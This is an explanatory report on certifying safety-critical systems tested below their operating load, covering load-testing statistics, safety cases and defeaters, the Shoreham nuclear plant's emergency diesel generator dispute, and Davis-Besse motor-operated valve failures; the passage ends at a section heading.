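# Certifying safety-critical systems tested below their operating load, from nuclear plant equipment to AI models

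## What a test below the operating load can show

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Before it goes into service, a regulator, manufacturer or other responsible body certifies it, which means accepting evidence that it is safe enough for its job. Much of that evidence comes from tests, and the test conditions are often milder than those the system will face in service. Engineers have faced this problem for decades with nuclear plant equipment and aircraft, and developers now face it with driverless cars and AI models.

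Suppose a workshop hoist will have to lift 1,000 kg. The installer raises and lowers 800 kg with it and finds nothing wrong. The test shows that this hoist held 800 kg once, on that day. It will probably hold 1,000 kg too, but that conclusion depends on the general knowledge that makers build hoists with spare strength, not on the test.

American practice for overhead cranes is instead to test above the rated load. OSHA (1989), the US workplace-safety agency, told a shipbuilder's rigging engineer that a crane's rating should not exceed 80% of its test load, so a crane meant to lift its full design load needs a test at 125% of that load unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise. By this rule, the 800 kg test supports a rating of 640 kg, and a hoist that must lift 1,000 kg needs a test at 1,250 kg.

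In this report, a load can be a weight, a pressure, a running time, a number of uses or a set of surroundings. The *operating load* is the most demanding use a system will meet in service, which is 1,000 kg for this hoist. The *required load* is the load that a rule obliges someone to demonstrate, often the operating load times a safety factor. With a factor of 1.25, it is 1,250 kg. The *test load* is the load the tester applied, here 800 kg. The *safety margin* is the load a system has been shown to bear minus the operating load, here −200 kg. *Extrapolation* means inferring behaviour at loads outside the tested range, by a formula, a model or a statistical fit. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

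Even a test at exactly the operating load would leave no margin. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Equipment Qualification in Operational Nuclear Power Plants* (1998), margin has to cover variation between manufactured items, errors in estimating the service conditions, and inaccurate instruments. Testers of nuclear equipment often test only one specimen, so the margin has to allow for how the untested ones might differ.

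### Four kinds of shortfall

A test can fall short in size, applying less force, pressure or power than the system will meet in service. Engineers who load-test a new bridge usually stop well below its design load. *Methodology for Diagnostic Load Testing* (Lantsoght, Bonifaz and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test on the Los Pajaros Bridge in Ecuador, under Spanish guidelines that call for about 60% of the design load. The design load for two lanes was 4,290 kilonewtons, and the eight trucks parked on the bridge weighed 2,352 kilonewtons together, or about 55% of that. If a bridge's deflections grow in proportion to the load during such a test, engineers assume that they will keep doing so up to the full design load.

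A test falls short in *duration* when it runs for fewer hours or cycles than the item must last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years.

A test can fall short in *number* even when every trial is fully realistic. Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation on 50 patients without a serious complication. If such a complication strikes one patient in 200, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no cases among the first 50, and the operation may go on to thousands of patients.

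The remaining shortfall is in *conditions*, where the circumstances of the test differ from those of service. Low-voltage cables in a nuclear plant can have small cracks, from rough installation or age, that nobody can detect in normal running. According to the IAEA guide, if a pipe breaks and fills the room with hot steam, moisture in those cracks can quickly cause short circuits. Even if such a cable has carried its full current for twenty years, twenty more years of dry service would give almost no information about how it would perform in steam. Statisticians and AI researchers call such a difference in kind *distribution shift*. More testing of the same type gradually makes up a shortfall in duration or number, but not one in conditions.

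### Responses to a shortfall

The obvious remedy is to test at full load, which for a hoist takes an afternoon and some weights. For other systems, this can be impractical. Finding the load that breaks a girder destroys the girder. Engineers can break a spare copy instead, but must then argue that the installed one is just as strong. A full test of equipment that has to work during a reactor accident would require an accident, so nuclear engineers expose specimens to simulated steam, heat and radiation instead. A satellite component that went through a full 15-year trial would be out of date before it flew.

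Engineers often combine the remaining responses. They can extrapolate from the loads they did test. They can set an *operating limit* that keeps service within what the test demonstrated. For example, the hoist that lifted 800 kg gets a plate reading 640 kg. OSHA (2009) confirms that employers may not load an overhead crane beyond its rating except to test it. Such a limit works only if people observe it. Engineers can also add margin by building the item stronger than their calculations require, so that it stays safe even if the calculations are somewhat wrong.

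Operators can also put the system into limited service, watch it, and widen its use in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for this common practice. The operator keeps early use small enough to contain the risk of mishaps, and safe operation then supports confidence in use at a larger scale. One weakness is that people exposed in the early stages bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well. Another is that the later stages must resemble the earlier ones. Even a long trial on quiet roads is poor evidence about safety on busy ones.

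### Extrapolation and thresholds

Extrapolation needs a reason to believe that the same mechanism governs both the tested range and the untested one. Buckling is the standard example of what happens when it does not. Stand a thin steel ruler on end, 300 mm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick, and press down on it. Under 10, 20 and 30 newtons it shortens by minute amounts, in strict proportion to the force. Someone who carried that straight line on to the point where the steel itself begins to yield would predict that the ruler can bear some 6,000 newtons. In fact it folds sideways at about 46, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. For a straight strut whose ends can pivot, the buckling load is

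P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section, and L is the length. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula at all. Below the threshold the ruler responds by compressing and above it by bending, and measurements of compression, however precise, concern the wrong mechanism.

A test below the operating load can give warning of a failure if it measures the right quantity. Real rulers are never perfectly straight, so they bow a little before they buckle, and the bow grows faster than the force. An engineer who tracks the bow gets a warning at 30 newtons.

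At low loads, a bridge's concrete deck and the steel girders beneath it sometimes act as one stiff unit even though they weren't designed to. Lantsoght and colleagues caution that the two may stop acting together at higher loads, and advise engineers not to count on this effect when they judge the bridge's capacity.

Tests of how long equipment lasts raise the same question, because engineers shorten them by running the equipment faster or under harsher conditions. Escobar and Meeker cite a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median bearing would fail after about 10 months, provided that the faster pace does not change the number of cycles a bearing survives. In another example, engineers ran light-emitting diodes at raised temperatures and currents to predict their life in ordinary use. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40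 milliamperes, a new kind of failure appeared. When the engineers included those readings, the fitted model gave physically impossible lifetimes, which alerted them to the problem. A wrong but plausible prediction would have been harder to catch, and Escobar and Meeker add that accelerated tests typically yield no useful information about errors in the model near the conditions of actual use.

The standards body ASTM treats the assumption that the failure mechanism stays the same as crucial to any estimate from such tests. This assumption has failed in practice. Engineers who aged materials for nuclear plants with a short, intense burst of radiation used to think that equal doses did equal damage, however fast they were delivered. The IAEA reports that research later showed the dose rate also matters for most rubber-like materials.

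### The rule of three

For a shortfall in number there is a simple calculation. Suppose that each use of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, and that no use affects any other. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

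(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3/n is an upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who might take a complication rate of zero as proof of safety, and gave it as valid for n above 30. With 10 trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so the error is on the cautious side.

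If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.003, or one failure in about 333 uses (the exact solution is 0.00299). If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. They also leave open a rate of 0.003, which would mean about 300 failures over 100,000 uses. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.0047. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the number of failure-free trials, lowering it to one in a million would take about three million of them.

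O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the derivation's assumptions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. For certification, the probability must also be the same in service as in the tests. A thousand 800 kg lifts without a failure put a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate at that load, but give no bound for lifts of 1,000 kg.

Testers can easily lose independence between trials without noticing. If a thousand trials consist of a hundred different situations, each run ten times with the same result, then n is 100 and the bound is 3%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence holds only approximately for the software that monitors a driverless car, because it makes consecutive decisions in much the same traffic. They also warn that when a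 log records that the software failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, even cautious use of the log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

The independence assumption matters more as the record of failure-free tests grows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who takes independence for granted with a sceptic who does not. At first their confidence in the software is about the same. As failure-free tests accumulate, the first assessor approaches certainty, while the sceptic's confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. One explanation for the fall is that tests that merely repeat each other would also produce a very long run without failures.

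### Safety cases and defeaters

Anyone who certifies a system on incomplete tests needs to explain why the tests are enough, usually in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. For the hoist, the claim is that it can safely lift 1,000 kg in this workshop. The evidence might be the 800 kg test, the maker's drawings and the certificates for the steel. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the rule that leads from what people know or assume to the claim under examination. The argument for the hoist could be that the frame bent under 800 kg by the amount predicted from the drawings, so the drawings are right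 about this hoist, and the breaking load predicted from them is far above 1,000 kg.

Safety engineers maintain such a document from the start of development until the system is retired. Developers of AI models have adopted the format, but Feakins and colleagues object that these developers tend to apply it only at release, to justify a finished product. In their view, the argument should include the decisions made during development.

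A *defeater* is a specific reason why a step in the case might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by whether they target the claim, the evidence or the inference. For the hoist, a defeater of the claim might be a report that another hoist of the same model dropped a 900 kg engine. A defeater of the evidence might be that nobody weighed the 800 kg test weight. A defeater of the inference might be that the brake grips at 800 kg but begins to slip at 950 kg, which the bending of the frame would not reveal.

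The writer of the safety case has to answer each defeater, either by refuting it or by changing the hoist or how it is used. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to AI, a defeater that is still unresolved may remain in the case as a *residual doubt*, a risk that the people approving the system must knowingly accept before it goes into service.

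## The emergency generators at the Shoreham nuclear plant

In the early 1980s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) sought a licence for Shoreham, a single-reactor nuclear power station in Suffolk County, New York. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep moving water past it. The pumps normally run on grid electricity. If the grid fails, on-site diesel generators must start within ten seconds and take over. Shoreham had three and needed two to shut down safely.

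General Design Criterion 17, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, requires this on-site supply to have "sufficient capacity and capability" to keep the core cooled after an accident. The rule doesn't specify a number of kilowatts or a margin, and much of the dispute was about what counts as sufficient.

The engine maker Transamerica Delaval built the generators. Each had an eight-cylinder diesel engine turning at 450 revolutions a minute, with a continuous rating of 3,500 kW and an overload rating of 3,900 kW for two hours in any 24. In June 1983 the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges, agreed to hear a complaint from Suffolk County about the engines and set the hearing for 29 August. On 12 August the crankshaft of generator 102 broke in two during a test.

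### The broken crankshaft

A crankshaft is the heavy steel shaft that turns the pistons' up-and-down motion into rotation. This one had run for 671 hours, including 254 at 3,500 kW and 19 at 3,900 kW, according to the staff evaluations that Berlinger (1985), who managed the NRC staff's review of the engines, submitted with his *Testimony of Carl H. Berlinger on Diesel Loads*. Inspectors then found cracks in the crankshafts of the other two generators.

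LILCO's consultants, Failure Analysis Associates, traced the break to fatigue. Each time a cylinder fires, it twists the shaft slightly. These stresses were far too small to break the shaft at once, but larger than the steel could withstand indefinitely. The maker had wrongly certified that the shaft met the industry's stress limits. In the NRC's *Partial Initial Decision on Emergency Diesel Generators* (1985), which closed this part of the case, the judges called the maker's stress calculations "grossly in error".

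LILCO fitted new crankshafts. The crankpins, the offset sections where the connecting rods attach, were 12 inches in diameter instead of 11, with a gentler curve where each pin meets the rest of the shaft. In a round bar, the stress from a given twisting force falls with the cube of the diameter, so the extra inch alone reduces it by about 23%.

Other parts were suspect too. In April 1984, the cast-iron cylinder block of generator 103 cracked down the front during a full-load test, and LILCO had to replace it. In September LILCO discovered that in the 1970s the maker had welded over cracks in another part of the blocks and painted over the repairs. Utilities with engines from the same maker formed an owners' group and listed 16 problem components. After this, nobody could rely on the maker's ratings, and the parties needed other evidence that the new crankshafts would last.

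### Calculating the stress

LILCO first offered calculations. The Diesel Engine Manufacturers Association (DEMA), a trade body, recommended a limit on the twisting stress in a crankshaft. Engineers describe the uneven twisting of the crankshaft in a running engine as a sum of sine waves called orders. DEMA's limit for the sum of the "major orders" was 7,000 pounds per square inch (psi) at all speeds from 5% below the rated speed to 5% above it.

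DEMA did not define which orders were major, so whether the engine passed depended on how many an engineer included. LILCO's expert Simon Chen added up six and got 5,101 psi at 3,500 kW and normal speed, well inside the limit. Professor Sarsten, who testified for the NRC staff, added up 24 and got 7,096 psi, or 7,851 psi at 5% overspeed. Failure Analysis Associates also used 24 and got 7,006 psi.

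Chen reasonably argued that a modern 24-term sum is a stricter test than DEMA intended when it set the limit in 1959, because engineers then had little computing power and added up only a few orders. The judges still preferred Sarsten's figures, partly because his method came closest to LILCO's measurement of how far the free end of a running crankshaft twisted back and forth. LILCO measured 0.693 degrees, while Sarsten's method gave 0.690 and Chen's gave 0.59.

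Failure Analysis Associates also made a fatigue calculation, using the broken and cracked shafts to estimate how much stress the new ones could stand. The calculation gave a safety factor of 1.48 at 3,500 kW. The staff and the county replied that the old shafts were a single, limited data point. The staff concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to either approve or disapprove" the new crankshafts at 3,500 kW or above.

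### Why ten million cycles

As a solution, the staff proposed running one engine until its crankshaft had gone through ten million stress cycles, then looking for cracks.

The reasoning is based on how steel fatigues. Engineers bend or twist identical samples repeatedly at a fixed stress, count the cycles until each one breaks, and plot stress against cycles. The lower the stress, the longer the samples last. For steels, the curve becomes nearly flat beyond a point called the "knee". A part that is still sound beyond the knee is under less stress than the level that causes fatigue, so more cycles at the same load should not break it. The staff chose ten million cycles because that is beyond the knee for all steels.

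A four-stroke engine repeats its pattern of firings once every two turns of the crankshaft. At 450 turns a minute that makes 225 cycles a minute, or 13,500 an hour, and

10,000,000 ÷ 13,500 ≈ 741 hours

The staff rounded this to 750 hours, which is a little over ten million cycles.

Shorter tests were unconvincing because they ran the engines for too few cycles. In early 1984 LILCO ran each rebuilt engine for about 100 hours at 3,500 kW or more, which is 1.35 million cycles. The original crankshaft of generator 102 broke after about 3.7 million cycles at such loads and about nine million in total. A crankshaft with the same flaw would probably have passed the 100-hour run.

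An endurance test of this kind involves extrapolating from about a month of running to an indefinite life. The shape of the fatigue curve supports that extrapolation at a load the engine has carried, but the test gives no direct evidence about a higher load.

### A lower rating

In August 1984 the staff had published an interim rule on load for all nuclear plants with engines from this maker. An engine could get a licence without the long test if its average piston pressure stayed below 185 psi. Otherwise, key components had to complete ten million cycles at or above the largest load that an emergency would put on the engine. The staff called the load demonstrated this way the *qualified load*.

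Shoreham's engines ran at 225 psi when they delivered 3,500 kW. At constant speed, pressure is proportional to power, so 185 psi corresponds to about 2,880 kW. LILCO's estimates of the emergency load were well above that, so it would have to run the test. The rule allowed it to test below 3,500 kW if it could show that no emergency would require more than the test load.

LILCO therefore reviewed its list of emergency equipment. It had earlier put the highest short-term load on generator 103 at 3,881 kW, which was why the overload rating was 3,900 kW. In July 1984 it reported that one cooling-water pump on that generator no longer needed to start automatically, and lowered its figure for the highest load on any generator to 3,500 kW. It then replaced some of the estimates with measurements. By September the highest short-term load on any generator was 3,291 kW, according to *TDI Diesel Generators*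 (1984), a letter to the NRC from John Leonard, the company's vice-president for nuclear operations. A figure of 3,300 kW would cover all three generators.

In the same letter Leonard tried to avoid the test he had promised on 24 August. He estimated its cost at about $1.4 million. He also pointed out that similar engines in Saudi Arabia had run at about this load, one for over 6,000 hours, without a crankshaft failure, and that generator 101 had already run for about 260 hours at 3,500 kW or more. These were sensible points, but the staff did not drop its request, and LILCO began the test four weeks later.

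The company used generator 103, whose new crankshaft had already run for about 220 hours at 3,500 kW or above. Between 8 October and 2 November, the company ran it for about 525 more hours at roughly 3,300 kW. Operators recorded 424 of those hours at 3,300 kW, 81 at between 3,300 and 3,400 kW, and 20 at up to 50 kW below 3,300 kW. The company counted both periods, for a total of about 745 hours, or just over ten million cycles. Inspectors found no cracks in the crankshaft.

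Counting the earlier hours was fair because they were harder on the shaft than the test required. But only one of the three crankshafts was tested, and the claim for the other two depended on all three being alike. The test was also run at normal speed. The judges interpolated from Sarsten's figures that the stress at 3,300 kW and 5% overspeed would be about 7,356 psi, above the DEMA limit, and remarked that an endurance run might provide no information about such conditions. Nobody pursued the point because Suffolk County had agreed not to challenge the crankshafts for continuous running up to 3,300 kW.

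LILCO still hoped the test would show that the shaft could carry more than 3,300 kW, and it had some support from the staff's metallurgist, Dr Bush. He reasoned that if 3,500 kW had been too much for the shaft, a crack would have started within the first three million cycles and grown large enough to see during the next seven million. Since there was no crack, he concluded that the shaft could run indefinitely at 3,430 kW at least, after an allowance of 70 kW for meter error. The judges accepted that a crack would grow quickly once started, but not that it would have started so soon. Bush relied on a table of past failures in assorted steel parts, which they thought he had compiled almost casually, and if he was right, the staff had no reason to ask for ten million cycles. They also wrote that LILCO's choice of a 3,300 kW test "speaks louder than words", and counted it against the company's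 case for a higher load.

The Board refused to extrapolate above the tested load, so LILCO had to reduce its claim to what the test had shown. This settled the argument about the steel, but it left LILCO almost no room for error on the emergency load, because its case now depended on that load really being below 3,300 kW.

### Whether an emergency would stay below 3,300 kW

LILCO estimated the load in the worst event the plant was designed for, in which the grid fails at the same moment as a pipe break drains cooling water from the reactor. It added up the power drawn by all the equipment that would run for more than a short time and got 3,253 kW for generator 101, 3,209 kW for generator 102 and 3,226 kW for generator 103. This left generator 101 a safety margin of 47 kW, or 1.4%.

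Suffolk County and New York State argued that this was too little to satisfy Criterion 17. They said LILCO had left out equipment that runs briefly or intermittently, had ignored meter errors, had let operators hold the load anywhere within 100 kW of the target during the test, and had not allowed for an operator switching on extra equipment. The table compares the load figures, in kilowatts, with the 3,300 kW limit.

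| Load considered | Generator 101 | Generator 102 | Generator 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest load measured in a simulated emergency | 2,834 | 2,807 | 3,072 |
| LILCO's calculated emergency load | 3,253 | 3,209 | 3,226 |
| The same, with all the brief loads at once | 3,331 | 3,285 | 3,285 |
| Calculated load plus the worst single operator error | 3,459 | 3,415 | 3,584 |
| Grid failure without a pipe break, plus the worst single operator error | 3,839 | 3,628 | 3,867 |

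The brief loads were motor-driven valves, which mostly finish moving in under a minute, and small pumps and air compressors. In *Diesel Generator Qualified Load Testimony*, Dawe, Notaro and Youngling (1985) argued for LILCO that these would never all run together, and that even if they did, only generator 101 would go over the limit, by 31 kW for a few minutes. The staff's worst case was higher, at 3,414 kW for one to three minutes. The staff also calculated that an engine picking up load might work as hard as it would at 3,800 kW, for less than 15 seconds.

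Neither overload is alarming in a part that fails by fatigue. The three-minute overload adds 675 cycles and the 15-second one adds 56, while generator 103's new crankshaft had already survived about three million cycles at 3,500 kW and above. The Board agreed that such short overloads did not matter.

LILCO's stronger argument came from a simulated emergency. Engineers had cut the plant off from the grid, sent a false accident signal and let the equipment start in its normal sequence. The highest measured loads were well below the calculated ones, and the measured load on generator 103 included a second cooling-water pump that would no longer start by itself. The calculation was higher because it assumed that everything ran at once and used the makers' nameplate ratings for about 70% of the load. When LILCO measured 27 items, only one drew more than its nameplate rating. The staff's witness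 said the simulation was not an accurate model of an accident but conceded that it gave a better estimate than the calculation. The county offered no specific evidence for its doubts, and the judges concluded that LILCO's calculated figures were on the high side.

Each generator's control-room wattmeter could be off by up to 140 kW and still meet its specification. Checks before and after the endurance run found errors of 60 to 70 kW, more than the 47 kW margin. If the meter read 70 kW too high during the test, the engine was delivering only about 3,230 kW, less than the calculated emergency load on generator 101. The county made this point, and the Board answered that the errors were small and would not stop the generators from doing their job.

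The record gives some support for that short answer. A second, digital instrument, accurate to about 0.6%, also recorded the load during the run. In an emergency the equipment starts automatically, regardless of the meter reading, and LILCO calculated that the load would be below 3,200 kW after 12 minutes and near 2,600 kW after an hour. On the 100 kW tolerance, the judges accepted that an engine connected to the grid cannot hold a perfectly steady load, and noted that operators had run the engine for far more hours above 3,300 kW than below it.

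### Relying on the operators

An operator who started the wrong pump could far exceed the margin. After a grid failure without a pipe break, one unneeded cooling pump of about 1,000 kW could bring generator 103 to 3,867 kW. This would have been acceptable under the old ratings because it is below 3,900 kW. Staff witnesses said that at other plants the staff normally checked that the short-time rating covered the emergency load plus the largest load an operator could add. Shoreham's engines no longer had a short-time rating that anyone trusted, so the control room operators now had to prevent an overload.

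LILCO's witnesses replied that such mistakes were unlikely. Operators would not need to do anything for the first ten minutes, when the load would be highest, and they would then start by turning off equipment the plant didn't need. An interlock kept one of the pumps in question from restarting while the accident signal lasted. To reach the highest figures, an operator would have to start the pump and also open a flow path that served no purpose. New procedures required operators to stay below 3,300 kW, and LILCO promised training, marks on the meters and an alarm.

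At first, the staff had not found reasonable assurance that operators would keep the generators within their capacity, according to the *NRC Staff Testimony* that Clifford, Buzy and Eckenrode (1985) filed in February. On a visit in January, they had learned that LILCO's training department had not yet started work on a training programme. Some of the written procedures would have instructed operators to overload the engines, and others gave them a choice of actions without criteria for choosing. Operators might also have to leave the control room during an accident to find out which equipment was running.

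A second visit at the end of February resolved most of these concerns. The staff now judged the training adequate and expected a step-by-step task analysis, due in May, to confirm that the operators could stay within the limit.

The staff's witnesses disagreed on how much the operators and written procedures mattered. Clifford and colleagues wrote that the staff could not certify the generators as reliable without assurance about the operators. Berlinger told the Board that the procedures were not necessary to show compliance with Criterion 17. He and the Board considered compliance a question of the plant's design, with the written procedures providing additional assurance.

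According to the argument about design, the industry standard for sizing a generator does not count operator errors as part of the load. Criterion 17 does require the plant to cope with any single failure, including one caused by an operator's mistake. But no single action at Shoreham could overload more than one generator, and if that generator failed, the remaining two could shut the plant down.

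This argument is reasonable for a single mistake, but much weaker if one cause can produce several. The staff had just found such a cause in the procedures, which would have led operators to overload the engines. A crew that misread the situation might also add the wrong load to two generators. Wayne Hodges, another staff witness, acknowledged that a single-failure analysis cannot assure the reliability of operators. LILCO's better defence was probably that metal fatigue takes time. An operator who noticed the alarm and corrected the mistake within ten minutes would have put the shaft through about 2,250 cycles.

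### The decision of June 1985

On 14 June 1985 the Board's three judges, Lawrence Brenner, George Ferguson and Peter Morris, unanimously found "reasonable assurance" that the generators could do their job at up to 3,300 kW. They agreed that procedures and training could not guarantee against operator error, but held that Criterion 17 did not require a margin for it. They gave little weight to the county's witnesses on procedures, neither of whom had been a licensed reactor operator. They left the remaining review to the staff.

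The approval covered only the first fuel cycle, about 18 months, and limited the engines' load. LILCO could test each engine for an hour a month at 3,300 kW, give or take 100. Outside these tests, an engine could run between 3,300 and 3,400 kW for a total of two hours, and it could never go higher. If an engine exceeded either allowance, LILCO had to inspect its crankshaft as soon as it could safely take the engine out of service. Otherwise LILCO would inspect the crankshaft at the first refuelling, concentrating on the three most heavily stressed crankpins. The control room also had to have an alarm for loads over 3,300 kW.

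The judges relied partly on the consultants' fatigue calculation to justify running above 3,300 kW, but only for about 20 hours per fuel cycle. The crankshaft of generator 103 had already run eleven times as long at higher loads.

### The appeal and the end of the plant

The county and the state appealed in July. Lanpher, Palomino and colleagues (1985), in their *Suffolk County and State of New York Brief in Support of Appeal*, compared Shoreham, a boiling water reactor, with 27 reactors of the same type that the NRC had licensed since 1969. On average, the continuous ratings of those plants' generators exceeded the emergency load by more than 24%, and the short-time ratings by more than 33%. The smallest difference at any plant was just under 10%. The Board had refused to hear this evidence, calling it irrelevant. The lawyers argued that when a rule contains no number, the best guide to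 its meaning is how the regulator has applied it. They also argued that the Board was holding a troubled set of engines to a lower standard than sound ones.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks if the other plants' ratings were untested manufacturers' figures, because LILCO's 3,300 kW came from a long endurance run. It still bears directly on what "sufficient" had meant in practice, and the Board could have admitted it as evidence and explained why it was not decisive. An NRC appeal board heard oral argument on the question.

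By then the generators were no longer the main obstacle. The Board's decision permitted only a low-power licence, up to 5% of the reactor's rated output, because a separate dispute about evacuating the surrounding area was unresolved. Suffolk County had refused to take part in emergency planning. In April 1985 another licensing board had ruled that LILCO could not carry out its own plan, and an NRC appeal board later upheld that result. LILCO had meanwhile planned to add generators from a different maker, Colt.

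Shoreham never entered commercial service. LILCO agreed with New York State in 1989 to close it, and the Long Island Power Authority eventually took over the company (Long Island Press, 2011). The reactor never got past low-power testing, so the diesels never had to carry the emergency load of a plant that had been running at full power.

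## Motor-operated valves in nuclear plants

LILCO could settle the dispute over Shoreham's crankshafts by claiming only what its endurance run had shown. The owner of a valve that must close after a pipe break cannot do the same, because the accident determines the pressure the valve must close against.

In a motor-operated valve, an electric motor turns gears that move a rod, called the stem, in and out. Most of the trouble described here concerned gate valves, in which the stem pushes a metal disc across the pipe to stop the flow and pulls it back to let the flow through. When the fluid pressure is higher on one side of the disc than on the other, the difference, called the *differential pressure*, forces the disc against its seat, and the motor has to overcome the resulting friction to move the disc. Without differential pressure, the load on the motor is small.

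For years, American plants tested these valves by opening and closing them and timing the stroke, as the industry code required. According to the NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-10, they usually did so under easy conditions, with no pressure or flow in the line.

### Davis-Besse, June 1985

Early on 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 90% power when one of its two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and shut itself down. These pumps send water to the steam generators, where heat from the reactor turns it into steam to drive the turbine. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Then the valves in the main steam lines closed when they should have stayed open, and the second pump, which ran on that steam, slowed until it could no longer deliver water.

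The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the next few minutes from interviews and plant records. An operator who wanted to start the emergency feedwater early pressed the wrong two buttons, which signalled a break in both steam lines, so the control system closed a valve on each emergency feedwater line. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but the two valves, AF-599 and AF-608, failed to reopen, either automatically or from the control room.

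Both emergency pumps had also shut down, but the closed valves alone would have kept the water out. Operators ran to the valves and opened them by hand. By the time any water arrived, the steam generators had essentially boiled dry. The plant escaped major damage and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity.

The valve motors were strong enough, but their *torque switches* shut them off. Toledo Edison, the plant's owner, calculated that opening a valve against 1,050 psi took 2.9 horsepower, and the motor could supply 4.0. A torque switch cuts the power when the turning force passes a set limit, to protect the valve from its motor. Because a disc needs a hard pull to come off its seat, a second switch bypasses the torque switch for the first part of the opening stroke. At Davis-Besse the bypass was supposed to last for 5% of the stroke, which technicians measured by counting turns of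 a handwheel. Their procedure didn't allow for the turns that only take up slack in the mechanism, so the bypass ended while the disc was still partly on its seat, and the torque switch cut the motor off.

A valve with this error passes a test done without differential pressure, because the disc slides off its seat so easily that the torque never gets near the limit.

After the event, Toledo Edison tested both valves with pressure on one side. AF-599 opened at 350 psi, only just opened at 750 and failed twice in a row at 1,050. AF-608 failed one of three tests at 1,050. Nobody had tested either valve this way before. The plant had recorded their safety function as closing only, so nobody had tried to show that they could reopen against pressure. The NRC team added that the industry generally did not test valves with differential pressure.

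AF-599 had already failed in March 1984, when it closed during another incident and would not reopen from the control room. Toledo Edison's engineers inspected it, found nothing wrong and concluded that the motor must have driven the disc too hard into its seat. They lowered the closing force, tested the valve without differential pressure, saw no problem and returned it to service. In safety-case terms, the March failure was a defeater, and the engineers answered it with a test that could not have detected the fault.

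### Bulletin 85-03

Other plants had problems similar to those at Toledo Edison's Davis-Besse plant. NRC Bulletin 85-03, *Motor-Operated Valve Common Mode Failures During Plant Transients* (1985), lists earlier cases. At the San Onofre plant in 1981, the valves on both trains of the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency, failed to operate against differential pressure. The plant had tested them at every refuelling, but without pressure. Two valves at the Trojan plant had failed in 1976 with the same bypass fault as at Davis-Besse. The NRC's *Issue 122* identified roughly 16 other plants from two reactor designers, plus some from Westinghouse, where emergency feedwater valves might fail to reopen in the same way.

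Oak Ridge National Laboratory surveyed 36 valves at four plants, recording motor current, torque and switch operation. Technicians had set the bypass switch wrongly on 75% of the valves, and on 56% the bypass ended before the valve was fully off its seat. The NRC cautioned that these valves would not necessarily have failed. The sample was small, but most of the valves in it had an error that the required tests could not catch.

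In the bulletin, the agency asked plant owners to work out the highest differential pressure for valves in a few important systems, set the switches accordingly, and test each valve at that pressure or justify not doing so. It did not require tests that would simulate a break in the valve's own pipe. Plants already in operation had two years to complete the work.

### The thrust equation

Setting a switch correctly requires knowing how hard the stem must push or pull. Valve makers and plant engineers calculated this with a standard formula:

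required thrust = (valve factor × disc area × pressure difference) + stem load + packing friction

American engineers measure thrust in pounds-force (lbf), each about 4.4 newtons. The disc area is the area the fluid presses on, so multiplying it by the pressure difference gives the force that holds the disc against its seat. The *valve factor* is the fraction of that force the stem must overcome to move the disc. It behaves much like a coefficient of friction but also depends on the shape of the disc. The *stem load* is the outward force of the fluid on the stem, equal to the line pressure times the stem's cross-section. It hinders closing and helps opening, so its sign changes with the direction of travel. *Packing friction* is the friction on the stem from the seal that stops fluid leaking out around it.

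The stem load is easy to calculate, and a test with no pressure measures the packing friction directly. Most of the uncertainty is in the valve factor, which a test with no pressure difference cannot measure because the first term is then zero, whatever the factor is. Engineers typically assumed a valve factor of 0.3 for gate valves.

### The full-flow tests

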